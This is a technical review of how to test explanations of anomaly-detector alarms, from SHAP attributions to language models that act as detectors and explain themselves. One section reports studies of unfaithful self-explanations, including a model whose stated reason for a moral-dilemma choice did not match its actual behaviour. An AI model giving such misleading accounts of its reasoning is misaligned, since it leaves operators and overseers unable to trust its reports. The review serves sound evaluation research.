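The same researchers also fed the forecaster false records of past consumption, too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The SHAP values described the forecaster's response to these inputs, and the texts described the SHAP values. Readers correctly called the resulting forecasts unreliable 30% of the time without the text and only 15% with it. With genuine records, the text raised the share of forecasts correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. In both cases the text raised the odds of a reader answering "reliable" two- to threefold, so it seems to have made readers more trusting whether or not the input was sound. An explanation can therefore match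 the model's behaviour in every comparison and still distract readers from a bad input.

### Choosing a replacement value

Most detectors can't run with a sensor's reading missing, so the tests must replace the reading with another value. The choice of that value can reverse the result.

Replacing a reading with zero to represent the absence of a signal can make the necessity test reject a correct explanation. Setting the compressor's temperature to 0 °C puts it 60 standard deviations below normal and raises the score from 18.5 to 3,602.5, so the alarm stays on and the explanation fails the test.

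The normal average works better here, but it is an unusually favourable replacement because real readings are rarely exactly average. Another method is to draw many replacements from normal operation and count how often the alarm clears. For the borderline alarm, random normal values clear it 99.7% of the time when they replace temperature, 85% when they replace vibration and 24% when they replace pressure. These rates separate the three sensors much better than a pass for each one.

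SHAP values also depend on a reference. With the average readings as the reference, the contributions to the original alarm are 16, 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 18.5. With the whole range of normal readings as the reference, each squared deviation has an average of 1, so the contributions become 15, 1.25 and −0.75, which add up to the same total when the baseline of 3 is included. Pressure's contribution becomes negative because its deviation of 0.5 is smaller than is typical of normal readings. "Pressure contributed slightly to the alarm" is therefore correct only with the first reference. The detector evidence should include the reference used.

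Sensors that normally move together cause further trouble. Suppose temperature and vibration have a correlation of ρ = 0.9 and the detector takes this into account:

s = (T² − 2ρTV + V²) / (1 − ρ²) + P²

If temperature and vibration both deviate by 4.0 and pressure by 0.5, the score is 17.1. Resetting vibration to its average raises the score to 84.5, because a very hot compressor with ordinary vibration breaks the usual pattern. Resetting both temperature and vibration lowers the score to 0.25.

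An engineer could instead set vibration to 3.6, the deviation expected at this temperature. The score then falls only to 16.25, and adjusting temperature while keeping vibration fixed gives the same result. Each sensor therefore appears unnecessary when tested alone, although the two together account for nearly all of the score. Testing correlated sensors as a group and naming the group in the explanation avoids this problem.

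In the correlated example, the edited input was itself out of distribution. This problem affects many explanation methods, and *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) criticises SHAP for evaluating feature combinations that the model has probably never seen. The problem is worse for an OOD detector, which is designed to react to unusual inputs. Blacking out part of a camera image could raise an alarm because of the black patch. It is safer to take replacement values from a real record that matches the uncited sensors, although a rare fault may have no such record.

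The edit also has to suit what the detector measures. SafeML measures the statistical distance between a buffer of readings and the training data, and resetting a single reading would barely change that distance. A test of the explanation "Temperatures ran higher than in training" must therefore change the temperatures throughout the buffer.

### How reliable attributions are

Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things. The gradient measures how fast the score would change with each deviation. For the original compressor alarm, the gradients are 8, 3 and 1, so vibration accounts for 25% of their total but only 12% of the score. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of attribution. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022)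 summarises earlier findings that many methods are sensitive to small changes in the input, to preprocessing or to their own settings.

Few studies measure the accuracy of attributions on anomaly detectors, and most of them compare the attribution with the anomaly, not with the detector. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) used labelled anomalies from ventilation units in buildings and from aircraft. If B_d is the blame an attribution assigns to sensor d and β_d is the blame in the label, the error over D sensors is

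error = (1/D) Σ |B_d − β_d|

Integrated gradients had significantly lower errors than SHAP and LIME on both datasets. The method adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, here the nearest normal point, to the flagged input. The researchers suspect it did better because following the whole path avoids local approximations.

*Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) takes pairs of similar records that differ in a known variable, treats one as the anomaly, and checks whether the attribution ranks that variable first. The variable responsible for a real anomaly is rarely known, so *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) substituted the feature that differed most between normal and anomalous data. The results were less coherent than on synthetic anomalies, and the researchers attribute this to the substitution.

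The most discouraging result comes from the cloud-storage benchmark by Stanzione and colleagues. They split each anomaly score from three of the best-performing detectors among the 171 measurements and checked whether the affected measurements ranked highest. The rankings were hardly better than random. They were worst for disk failures, which affected 4 or 12 measurements on average, and best for simultaneous crashes of storage software, which affected about 140. With that many affected, even a random ranking would have put mostly affected measurements at the top.

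The study shows that these scores would often point an explainer to the wrong component. The scores may still have described the detectors accurately, because the labels mark only the components the researchers disturbed, and a detector may have responded to knock-on effects elsewhere in the system.

*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) makes the opposite mistake. Its explanations classify an image anomaly as logical, such as a wrong number of parts, or structural, such as damage. They matched the true type in 73.8% of cases, which the paper presents as evidence that they are faithful to the detector. But this agreement measures whether the explanations are correct about the anomaly. If the detector flagged a damaged part because it miscounted the parts, a faithful explanation would report the miscount and be counted as wrong.

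To test whether an attribution method is faithful, engineers need a detector for which they already know how much each input contributes to the score. Zhou and colleagues do something similar for classifiers by modifying datasets so that they know what the attributions should be, and they found deficiencies in all three kinds of method they tested. For anomaly detection, the sum-of-squares detector would be a reasonable start. If a method cannot recover that detector's contributions for a stated reference, engineers should not trust it on an autoencoder. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because the simple detector has none of the interactions that make the autoencoder hard to explain. Engineers still have to test the method on the real detector by resetting the highest-ranked sensors and checking whether the score falls.

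### False evidence and randomised detectors

Another check corrupts the detector's evidence before the explainer receives it, while leaving the monitored input unchanged. The engineer might swap the contributions of temperature and pressure, reverse their signs, or substitute the evidence from a different alarm. If the explainer still writes the same text, that text did not depend on the detector and must have come from the readings, the prompt or the language model's general knowledge.

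The idea resembles a test from research on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the pixels behind a classification. They compared a trained network's maps with those produced after replacing its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and with those from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were random. Those maps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges in the image, which an edge detector can do without a network.

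Integrated gradients, the most accurate method on the ventilation and aircraft data, still produced maps showing the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised much of the network. But the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the randomisation began, and an engineer who looked only at which pixels stood out would have missed this.

The same test can show that the compressor's evidence is bad. If the temperature's standard deviation were 4 °C and the vibration's 0.2 mm/s, the same readings would contribute 1 and 36 to the score, and vibration would be the main reason for the alarm. A ranking by percentage change puts vibration first for both detectors, so it cannot describe what either one computes. Most anomaly detectors have no labels to shuffle, but engineers can shuffle each sensor's training readings separately. This keeps each sensor's range but destroys the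 relations between sensors, so attributions for a detector that relies on those relations should change.

Randomising the detector tests whether the evidence depends on it. To test whether the text depends on the evidence, an evaluator can corrupt the evidence instead. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) reports an experiment that did this, although it was designed to validate the paper's error measures. The SHAP values were shuffled among the four most important features before GPT-4o wrote its explanations. All 60 texts then disagreed with the original SHAP table, so the shuffled values had clearly affected them.

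A harsher version reversed both the order of the four features and all their signs. A model that reported this table accurately would have got nearly every sign wrong compared with the original.

| Model | Signs that agreed with the original table, despite the reversal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 15–18% |

The researchers had expected about 4%, based on the models' ordinary error rates. The models followed the false order almost completely but restored many of the original signs, which they had not been shown. In the student data, they most often restored the sign for the number of past failures, where the false table indicated that failing classes had helped a student pass. Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same tendency with true but surprising evidence. The models in the 2024 experiment are old, and newer ones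 may follow the table more closely, but the test is easy to repeat for any model.

Shen used more controls, but tested predictions rather than explanations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicted whether clinical trials would finish, given evidence about how features of their protocols related to past outcomes. Shen scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, on which guessing gets 50.

| What the model received | Balanced accuracy |
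|---|---|
| Only the trial protocol | 61.0 |
| True evidence | 71.2 |
| Another model's prediction, without the evidence | 65.7 |
| Evidence with every direction reversed | 18.2 points below the protocol alone |

When Shen removed the evidence but kept the instruction to revise the answer, revision hardly changed accuracy. The improvement came from the content of the evidence, not from the instruction. An alarm explainer needs the same comparison. If its text is much the same when it receives only the readings and the fact of the alarm, the detector evidence adds little.

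GPT-5.6 Terra behaved differently in Shen's experiment. Its accuracy was about the same with reversed evidence (63.7) as with no evidence (62.9). Resisting bad information is a strength in a model that forecasts trials, but it could be a fault in an explainer. A detector can respond in ways that make no physical sense, and an explainer that silently corrects the evidence will hide the behaviour a safety engineer needs to see. The explainer should report implausible evidence as given and state that it looks wrong. An evaluation should count such warnings separately from silent corrections.

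Tests of how explanations affect readers also need a control. Lukassen and colleagues gave some of their language-model readers an explanation written for a different week and asked them to estimate the forecast's error. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong text. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 in the same order. The researchers conclude that adding text raised confidence regardless of its content. This is plausible, but the wrong text's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance. Running the experiment with human operators would show whether they use the content of an alarm explanation.

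### Repeating the explanation

An explainer may also give different reasons for the same alarm on different runs. If it gives temperature as the main reason in 60 of 100 runs and vibration in the other 40, at least 40 of the explanations are wrong about the main reason. Running the explainer repeatedly can therefore reveal errors without access to the detector.

Setting the language model's randomness (its "temperature") to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran the same 60 explanations four times at this setting. GPT-4o's average accuracy in ranking features ranged from 90.4% to 97.5%, though some of this variation may come from the model used to read the texts.

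The attributions can vary too. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that resampled SHAP values had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to a fixed set over 30 runs, where 1 means identical proportions. Large contributions dominate this measure, so it can stay high when small ones change. The two sets of SHAP values for the compressor have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but only one shows pressure raising the score. A stability report should therefore include how often signs and ranks change.

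Retraining the detector introduces another source of variation. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares explanations from m models that differ only in the randomness of their training. For each explanation eᵢ, it calculates the correlation with the average of all the others, ē₋ᵢ, and then takes the mean:

stability = (1/m) Σ corr(eᵢ, ē₋ᵢ)

The explanations were almost perfectly stable on a simple text task, and slightly less stable when the researchers shuffled the words. If an anomaly detector's attributions had low stability, engineers would have to repeat their faithfulness tests after every retraining. Low stability would not prove the attributions unfaithful, because two detectors trained on the same data can raise the same alarm for different reasons.

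Engineers should vary one part at a time to find which is unstable. They should rerun the language model on fixed evidence, rerun the attribution on a fixed input, change the readings by no more than the sensors' normal noise, and retrain the detector. A stable explanation can still be wrong every time. The credit explainer that Pratama and Tseng audited would have repeated its reversed signs in every run. The compressor's explainer could name vibration as the cause in 100 runs out of 100. A single run of the detector with vibration reset would reveal the error, because the alarm would remain.

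## When the language model is itself the detector

Engineers can also use a language model as the detector by giving it each message, image or window of readings and asking whether anything is wrong. The same model then gives a reason for its decision, called a *self-explanation*. Engineers have no separate detector evidence, such as a table of SHAP values, to compare it with, but they can still compare it with the input, and they can change the input and run the model again.

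Asking a language model to explain its decision can also change the decision, because the model's output depends on the whole prompt. An autoencoder, by contrast, gives a pump the same score whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking for an explanation made language models' predictions less accurate. Engineers can keep the request from affecting the decision by making it in a separate, later call. But that call includes only the input and the decision, with no record of how the model reached it, so the explanation has much the same basis as one from a separate explainer that gets no detector evidence.

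### Cyberattacks on energy control systems

Kong and colleagues used a two-call design to detect attacks on Modbus, a protocol that carries measurements and commands in power-grid control systems. They labelled each message in two public datasets, LeMay and CIC Modbus 2023, as "normal" or "critical". In CIC, every message sent during an attack counts as critical, even if it is harmless. An alarm on a harmless message would then count as correct, although any explanation of what was wrong with the message would be false.

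The researchers reduced each message to six tokens: its direction, its function code (the kind of command), the device concerned, its length, the time since the previous message, and any error code. The model received no measurements, so it could not alert an operator to a false reading in a message.

In the first call, GPT-4o received a prompt to act as a security analyst protecting a power grid. The prompt included an explanation of the tokens, a few normal and critical examples, and three principles: commands that change equipment are riskier than commands that read from it; machines communicate at regular intervals, while attackers tend to send bursts; and undefined or malformed function codes are always critical. The model returned a label, a confidence score and a one-sentence rationale.

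In the second call, the same model received the message and the label, which it could not change. It copied out the tokens that supported the label, named the kind of risk and proposed a one-token change that would reverse the label. The explanation that Kong and colleagues tested therefore came from a different call than the decision. The first call also asked for a rationale, which could have affected the label. The researchers stored these rationales for operators to read but did not test them.

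One study compared GPT-4o with several trained detectors, including LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and critical messages. Each F1 score balances false alarms against misses.

| Dataset and detector | Macro-F1 | Critical messages detected |
|---|---|---|
| LeMay, GPT-4o | 0.982 | 100% |
| LeMay, LightGBM | 0.999 | 100% |
| CIC, GPT-4o | 0.983 | 96% |
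| CIC, LightGBM | 0.966 | 88% |

On LeMay, GPT-4o scored 0.982 and LightGBM 0.999, a small gap that corresponds to a large difference in false-alarm rates. Neither detector missed a critical message, so all their errors were false alarms. The reported figures imply that GPT-4o flagged about 4% of normal messages and LightGBM less than 0.2%. More than half of the test messages were critical, but on a network where only 1 message in 1,000 is critical, GPT-4o's rates would produce roughly 40 false alarms for every true alarm.

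The CIC result favours GPT-4o but is harder to trust. Kong and colleagues write that the model's few errors were mostly false alarms, whereas their figures imply that nearly all were missed attacks. The two rows also seem to describe different data. If a detector has error rate e, recall R (the share of critical messages it detects) and F1 score F on critical messages, the share of critical messages in its test set must be

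e / (2R × (1/F − 1))

This gives about 41% for GPT-4o and 20% for LightGBM, although both supposedly used the same test set.

### What the cited tokens show

Kong and colleagues then tested the explanations from the second call by editing messages and running the first call again.

| Check | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Every cited token appears word for word in the message | 100% |
| Keeping only the cited tokens preserves the label, with no loss of confidence | 95.64% |
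| Removing the cited tokens changes the label | 73.15% |
| The same, for messages labelled critical | 95.27% |
| The same, for messages labelled normal | 44.19% |
| The proposed change to one token reverses the label | 23.43% |

The 100% score for verbatim citation shows only that the model invented no tokens. A program that copied tokens at random would score the same. Similarly, *AnomalyJev* (2026) reports that scoring explanations only for accuracy against the image does not penalise trivial ones, such as "an anomaly at the left of the image". Under that scoring, any of the tested models would rank first or second if its explanations gave only a verdict.

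The necessity result for critical messages is the strongest evidence in the study. Removing the cited tokens almost always stopped the model from raising the alarm. The lower figure for normal messages makes sense, because no particular token makes a message normal; it only has to contain no suspicious ones.

Both the necessity and the sufficiency results lack a control with randomly chosen tokens. An explanation that cites three tokens covers half the message, and removing any half might change the label. The model's confidence fell by an average of 0.084 when the researchers removed one cited token, 0.148 when they removed two and 0.200 when they removed three. Removing random tokens might produce the same pattern. The prompts may also account for some of the agreement. If the classifier follows a rule that certain function codes are critical, a second call to the same model can cite the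 code because it recognises the code as risky, without any information about the first call.

The counterfactuals did much worse. A typical one proposes replacing function code 129 with code 3 to make a message normal. More than three-quarters of the proposals failed, although this includes cases where the model gave no valid edit. An incident record should not include a counterfactual unless the system has tested the edited message and the label changed.

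### Driving scenes

A camera system that recognises trucks and traffic lights may still stop for a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. A language model's general knowledge should help in such cases, and Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They collected 12 scenes of the kind that real autonomous vehicles had mishandled, including this one. An object detector turned each image into a list of phrases, and four language models used the list to state their confidence that the scene contained an anomaly. That confidence was at least 50% in 38 of the 48 judgements. For a police officer directing traffic by hand, two models gave 82% and 85%, and the other two gave 5% and 10%.

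The experiment included no normal scenes, so it did not measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "anomaly" would have scored perfectly. The object detector's vocabulary also contained phrases written for these 12 scenes, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", so the researchers had done some of the recognition themselves.

In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that accepts images, and found that false alarms were the main problem when they included normal scenes. Their videos are mostly simulated, and the danger in them lies in how people relate to each other, as when a child runs away from a guardian. They showed the model 220 anomalous frames and 80 normal ones and asked it four questions about them.

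| Question | Anomalous frames flagged | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| What are the important objects? | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| What will each person or vehicle do next? | 27.3% | 42.5% |
| What should the car do now? | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Is anything dangerous or unusual? | 100% | 100% |

The last question also asked the model to describe the danger, so it described a nonexistent danger for every normal frame. A larger model might do better. A model given video might also do better, because it is hard to tell from a still image who is running from whom.

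Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) got better results with real driving images in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* They had a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather, and then judge the image with these descriptions in the prompt. Asking for the descriptions first raised recall by about 18.5 percentage points over simpler prompts.

Their best detector, however, no longer writes descriptions that an operator could read. Brusnicki and colleagues used the two-step method to help label images, and the descriptions improved those labels. After people corrected some of the labels, the researchers used them to train a smaller model that classifies an image in one step. It detected 90.8% of anomalies and had an accuracy of 93.8%. The researchers describe the test images as "balanced", which probably means that half were normal. If so, the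 model falsely flagged about 3% of the normal images.

### Satellite telemetry

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, simulated faults that made readings from the sensors used to control a satellite's orientation freeze, shift by a constant amount or drift. They asked two open-weight language models either to mark the anomalous readings directly or to forecast the next readings, and counted a large forecasting error as an anomaly. They compared both methods with detectors trained on normal telemetry. The table gives average F1 scores for DeepSeek-V3, the better language model, and GCAD, a trained forecaster.

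| Detector | One signal | Several signals, faulty sensor not in use | Several signals, faulty sensor in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, marking readings | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GCAD | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Half of the test readings were anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.67. DeepSeek-V3 beat that only when it forecast a single signal. With several signals, the two language models classified 41% to 57% of the time windows correctly, which is close to guessing. Liu and colleagues found that the models mistook normal fluctuations in other signals for anomalies. If the models had also explained their alarms, they would probably have named healthy sensors as the cause.

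Forecasting, the easier method to check, also gave better detection than direct marking for both models.

The researchers also replayed a real gyroscope fault from July 2022 that led to structural damage. Qwen3, the other model, raised an alarm promptly when the fault began, but it also raised two false alarms, lasting 56 seconds in total, in the 1,000 seconds before the fault. For direct marking, the study's prompts usually included one normal and three faulty examples, but for forecasting the researchers added only a normal example, which removed the false alarms. Adding similar stretches of past telemetry instead produced a false alarm of more than four minutes. This is one event, and the researchers selected the model and method using their earlier results.

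### Can a self-explanation be faithful?

An explanation may not support the decision it accompanies. *Representation--Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) used two language models to judge explanations from a Qwen model that had not been trained for the task. By their assessment, only 78% to 79% of the explanations supported the Qwen model's own verdict. A system can screen for this mismatch before an operator reads the explanation, but an explanation that supports the decision may still give the wrong reason for it.

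Much of the doubt about self-explanations goes back to 2023. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used hidden cues to bias a model's answers and checked whether its explanations mentioned the cues. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first. Mayne and colleagues object that tests with hidden cues become uninformative as the cues stop affecting models' answers, because an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a cue that had no effect.

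Mayne and colleagues used a prediction test, which measures an explanation's normalised gain, the share of a predictor's errors that the explanation removes. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics, with five other models as predictors. Self-explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

The gain varied widely around the average. It was 42.8% for diabetes predictions but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset it was negative or indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped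 the men and women.

Mayne and colleagues warn that an average-case measure may not give enough assurance in safety-critical settings that need worst-case guarantees. If 7% of a detector's explanations were as misleading as this one, a plant with 50 alarms a week would get three or four such explanations each week, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. The explanations could still help engineers learn from hundreds of alarms how a detector generally behaves.

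Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful, because a language model produces them by the same process as its answers and has no information about that process. In a relevant experiment, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain fell from 30–36% to 28–33%, so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from text that another model could have written without access to the first model's decision.

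Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence of self-knowledge. The difference could also arise because a model associates the same symptoms with a disease when it decides and when it explains. Either way, a detector's self-explanations would be only slightly more informative than a good outsider's.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that the usual tests of faithfulness, which edit the input and rerun the model, do not suit language models. Some of their objections call for better experiments. A model can give different answers to the same input, so engineers should repeat each test. Removing a comma can change an answer, so engineers should also compare removing the cited tokens with making irrelevant edits of the same size. Kong and colleagues' results are open to this second objection because their experiments had no such control.

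Another objection is that a model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. For example, it may still call a review positive after someone has removed every positive word. This is a weaker reason to abandon the tests, because if an explanation attributes the alarm to function code 129 and the alarm remains without that code, the explanation is wrong or incomplete regardless of what kept the alarm on. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can be evidence of unfaithfulness.

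They also warn that edited inputs can look unnatural and cause strange behaviour. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by using real records. Herrewijnen and colleagues set prediction tests of this kind aside in a footnote, so their paper does not address that approach. But a plant has few real records that resemble an unfamiliar fault, and operators would depend on the explanation most during such a fault.

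### Looking inside the model

Engineers with access to a model's internals do not have to rely on its own account. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied language models trained on simulated logs of office workers with no recorded misuse. The anomaly score for a day is the average difficulty of predicting each token xₜ in its log from the earlier ones:

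s(x) = (1/T) Σ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens scored. This detector supplies evidence, because anyone can see which parts of the log raised the score. Some of those parts described the person's job and personality, not what they did that day. When Angdembay scored only the behaviour, the chance that a day of misuse outscored the same person's normal day rose from 68% to 85%. Explaining some of the high scores as "unusual activity" would therefore have been misleading.

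Explaining what the model did internally proved harder. Angdembay removed five patterns of neuron activity that were most active on days of misuse. The model's predictions got worse, but no more on those days than on matched normal days, so the patterns did not specifically represent misuse. The measured effect also depended on the control, an edit that resembles the removal as closely as possible but leaves the patterns in place. In 33 of 34 runs, shifting the definition of similarity at most 18% of the way from one standard measure to another was predicted to be enough to erase the effect. Engineers can test more when they have access to a model's internals, but their conclusions can still depend on small choices in the test.

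### Unfamiliar situations and checkable reasons

The main reason to use a language model as the detector is that it may recognise situations for which nobody wrote a rule or collected examples. The evidence for this is still limited. The best driving detector was trained on labelled anomalies from the same collection as its test images, and GPT-4o was given rules and examples for judging Modbus traffic. Without such help, the language models did much worse than a trained detector on satellite telemetry with several signals.

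In exchange, engineers lose a score they can break down and a detector they can rerun quickly and cheaply. Kong and colleagues report a median time of 0.91 seconds per message, after excluding unusually slow calls. Running ten repeats of a necessity test and ten of a random control in sequence would take about 18 seconds per alarm. That is acceptable for a weekly audit, but an operator may not be able to wait that long. At their reported prices of $0.42 to $1.42 per 1,000 messages, monitoring 20 messages a second would cost roughly $700 to $2,500 a day.

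If a trained detector already works well, a language model can run alongside it and raise additional alarms, labeled as coming from the language model. Operators still have the trained detector's evidence for the faults it can detect.

The language model can also supply only one step of the decision. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) ask a model what a car should do in a scene, without showing it what the car did. A fixed rule then compares the expected action with the car's actual movement. On 235 generated video clips, this method detected 77.3% of anomalies, compared with 53.6% for a model that judged the video directly. It also raised the false alarm rate on normal clips from 7.2% to 12.0%.

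An alarm from this monitor comes with a reason, such as "The car should have stopped, but it kept moving", which describes the same mismatch that the rule used to raise the alarm. It is hard to trace why the model expected the car to stop, but a person who watches the clip can judge whether the car should have stopped.

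## Testing explanations on faults whose cause is known

Real faults are too rare to show how often an explainer names the right cause, but engineers can cause faults deliberately. If they partly block a cooling pump's strainer and the explainer writes "worn bearing", they know the explanation is wrong without taking the pump apart.

Such a test starts with a list of faults, ideally from the hazard analysis. The engineers inject each fault many times, in the machine, a simulator or recorded data, and keep the runs that set off the detector. They then compare the cause named in each explanation with the fault they injected. The test also needs alarms with no fault behind them, such as the pump's alarm on a cold morning, to show whether the explainer invents a fault for every alarm.

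The engineers should set the scoring rules before the test. An explanation that lists a blocked strainer, a worn bearing and a loose sensor will often include the right answer, so the rules have to limit how many causes the explainer may name. The engineers also have to decide whether "cannot tell" counts as an error. The results should list the causes the explainer named for each fault, since an average can hide an explainer that always gives the same answer.

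### Six ways to spoil an image

Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, ran a test of this kind on two image classifiers. One sorted pictures of a simulated lunar surface into kinds of terrain, such as smooth ground or the inside of a crater. The other read seven German speed limits, from 30 to 120 km/h. The detector was a competency score, which estimates how likely the classifier is to be right:

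competency = p_max × p_in

Here p_max is the probability the classifier gives to the class it ranks highest. The other factor, p_in, is the estimated probability that the image comes from the training distribution, based on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the image. A score below a threshold corresponds to an alarm.

The researchers prepared 600 low-scoring images for each classifier, 100 for each of six causes. For five of the causes, they altered high-scoring images by changing the brightness, contrast or saturation, adding random noise, or compressing the image until it looked pixelated. The sixth cause was content absent from the training data: astronauts and human-made structures on the moon, and 20 km/h signs.

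Pohland and Tomlin used LLaMA 3.2, an open model with 11 billion parameters, as the explainer. They described the training set and the competency score to it in general terms, then asked what in the image might have lowered the classifier's confidence. In some runs they also gave it a counterfactual, a similar image presented as one on which the classifier was more confident. They made these counterfactuals in three ways, all using the detector's autoencoder, and judged by hand whether each explanation gave the true cause. The ranges below cover the three methods.

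| True cause | Lunar, image only | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, image only | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 18.8% | 34.7–37.2% | 19.0% | 29.2–30.8% |

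A program that always wrote "The image is pixelated" would get 100 of the 600 answers on this test right, or 16.7%. Without a counterfactual, LLaMA did only slightly better, with 113 and 114 right. In the paper's examples, it called an over-bright speed sign blurry and pixelated, and a noisy one "heavily pixelated". Pixelation therefore looks like its default answer. If so, the scores of 91% and 98% greatly overstate its ability to recognise pixelation. The examples can only suggest this, because the paper doesn't count how often the model gave each answer.

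The counterfactuals helped mainly with noise, which accounted for about two-thirds of the extra correct answers on the lunar images and more than four-fifths of those on the signs. They hardly helped with the 20 km/h signs, although a counterfactual could show a familiar digit in place of the unfamiliar 2. The explainer also sometimes reversed the comparison. For example, it blamed low confidence on too little contrast in an image whose contrast the researchers had increased.

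It isn't clear that the improvement came from information about the detector. A method that simply rebuilt the most similar normal image did about as well as one that adjusted the counterfactual until the competency score rose. The explainer may have benefited mostly from having a clean image to compare with the damaged one. An ordinary photograph of the same scene, chosen without using the detector, would have been a useful control.

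LLaMA 3.2 dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a newer model would score. The model became much more accurate after Pohland and Tomlin fine-tuned it on 3,000 further images for each dataset, paired automatically with stock sentences such as "The original image is over-saturated." Without counterfactuals, the fine-tuned model named the right cause for 98.2% of the lunar images and 99.8% of the signs. Adding counterfactuals reduced its lunar accuracy to about 96%.

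### Right about the cause without seeing the detector

The fine-tuned explainer reached 98% accuracy with a prompt that contained the image and the fact that the classifier was not confident, but no score, attribution or other detector output for that image. It had learned to sort images into six kinds of damage. If another detector had flagged the same images for different reasons, the explainer would have written the same sentences and still scored 98%. Accuracy about the cause therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the detector's reasons.

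For five of the six causes, the undamaged images had scored high, so the injected damage did lower the competency score. "The image is over-saturated" was therefore roughly right about the detector as well as the image. But the researchers ensured this when they selected the images. In service, a camera may have both glare and a dirty lens, and the detector may have responded to only one of them. Even in the experiment, the explanation did not show whether the classifier became less certain or the autoencoder rebuilt the image badly.

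Two other methods of making counterfactuals, whose results Pohland and Tomlin did not give to the explainer, changed the image to raise the score while keeping either the image or the classifier's internal features close to the original. They made the score high for 96% and 98% of the speed signs, but the changes were often hard to see and generally did not correct the true cause. For example, an over-bright sign could apparently stay over-bright and still get a high score.

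The researchers reasonably preferred counterfactuals that showed what was wrong with the image. The other two would still help an engineer who wanted to know how the detector worked, because they suggest that the score also depends on details other than brightness and contrast.

Putting two faults in each image would help separate the two kinds of accuracy. Suppose engineers make speed signs that are both too bright and noisy, then undo one fault at a time and rerun the detector. They keep 100 images for which only removing the noise clears the alarm and 100 for which only correcting the brightness does. An explainer given only the image would name the responsible fault about half the time, unless the severity of the faults indicated which one it was. An explainer that used good detector evidence should do much better, whereas both might score 98% with one fault per image.

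### Storage failures, with increasing help

Stanzione and colleagues tested five more recent language models, including versions of Claude and Grok, on their recordings of a cloud-storage system with injected faults, some simultaneous and others sequential. Each model answered a questionnaire about whether there was an anomaly, its type and severity, when it occurred, and one measurement it affected.

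The models answered first with no help, then after being told whether there was an anomaly, and finally after also being told which components it affected. The table gives F1 scores for the first three questions and accuracy for the last two. The ranges cover different ways of presenting the data.

| Question | Average with no help | Best model's score | Gain from a correct alarm | Gain from also knowing the components |
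|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an anomaly? | 0.43–0.48 | – | Answer supplied | Answer supplied |
| What type is it? | 0.14–0.21 | 0.23 (Claude) | Negligible | 4.7 points |
| How severe is it? | At most 0.16 | 0.19 (Claude) | Negligible | Negligible |
| Which measurement did it affect? | 1–2% | 4% (Grok) | 7.2 points | Answer supplied |
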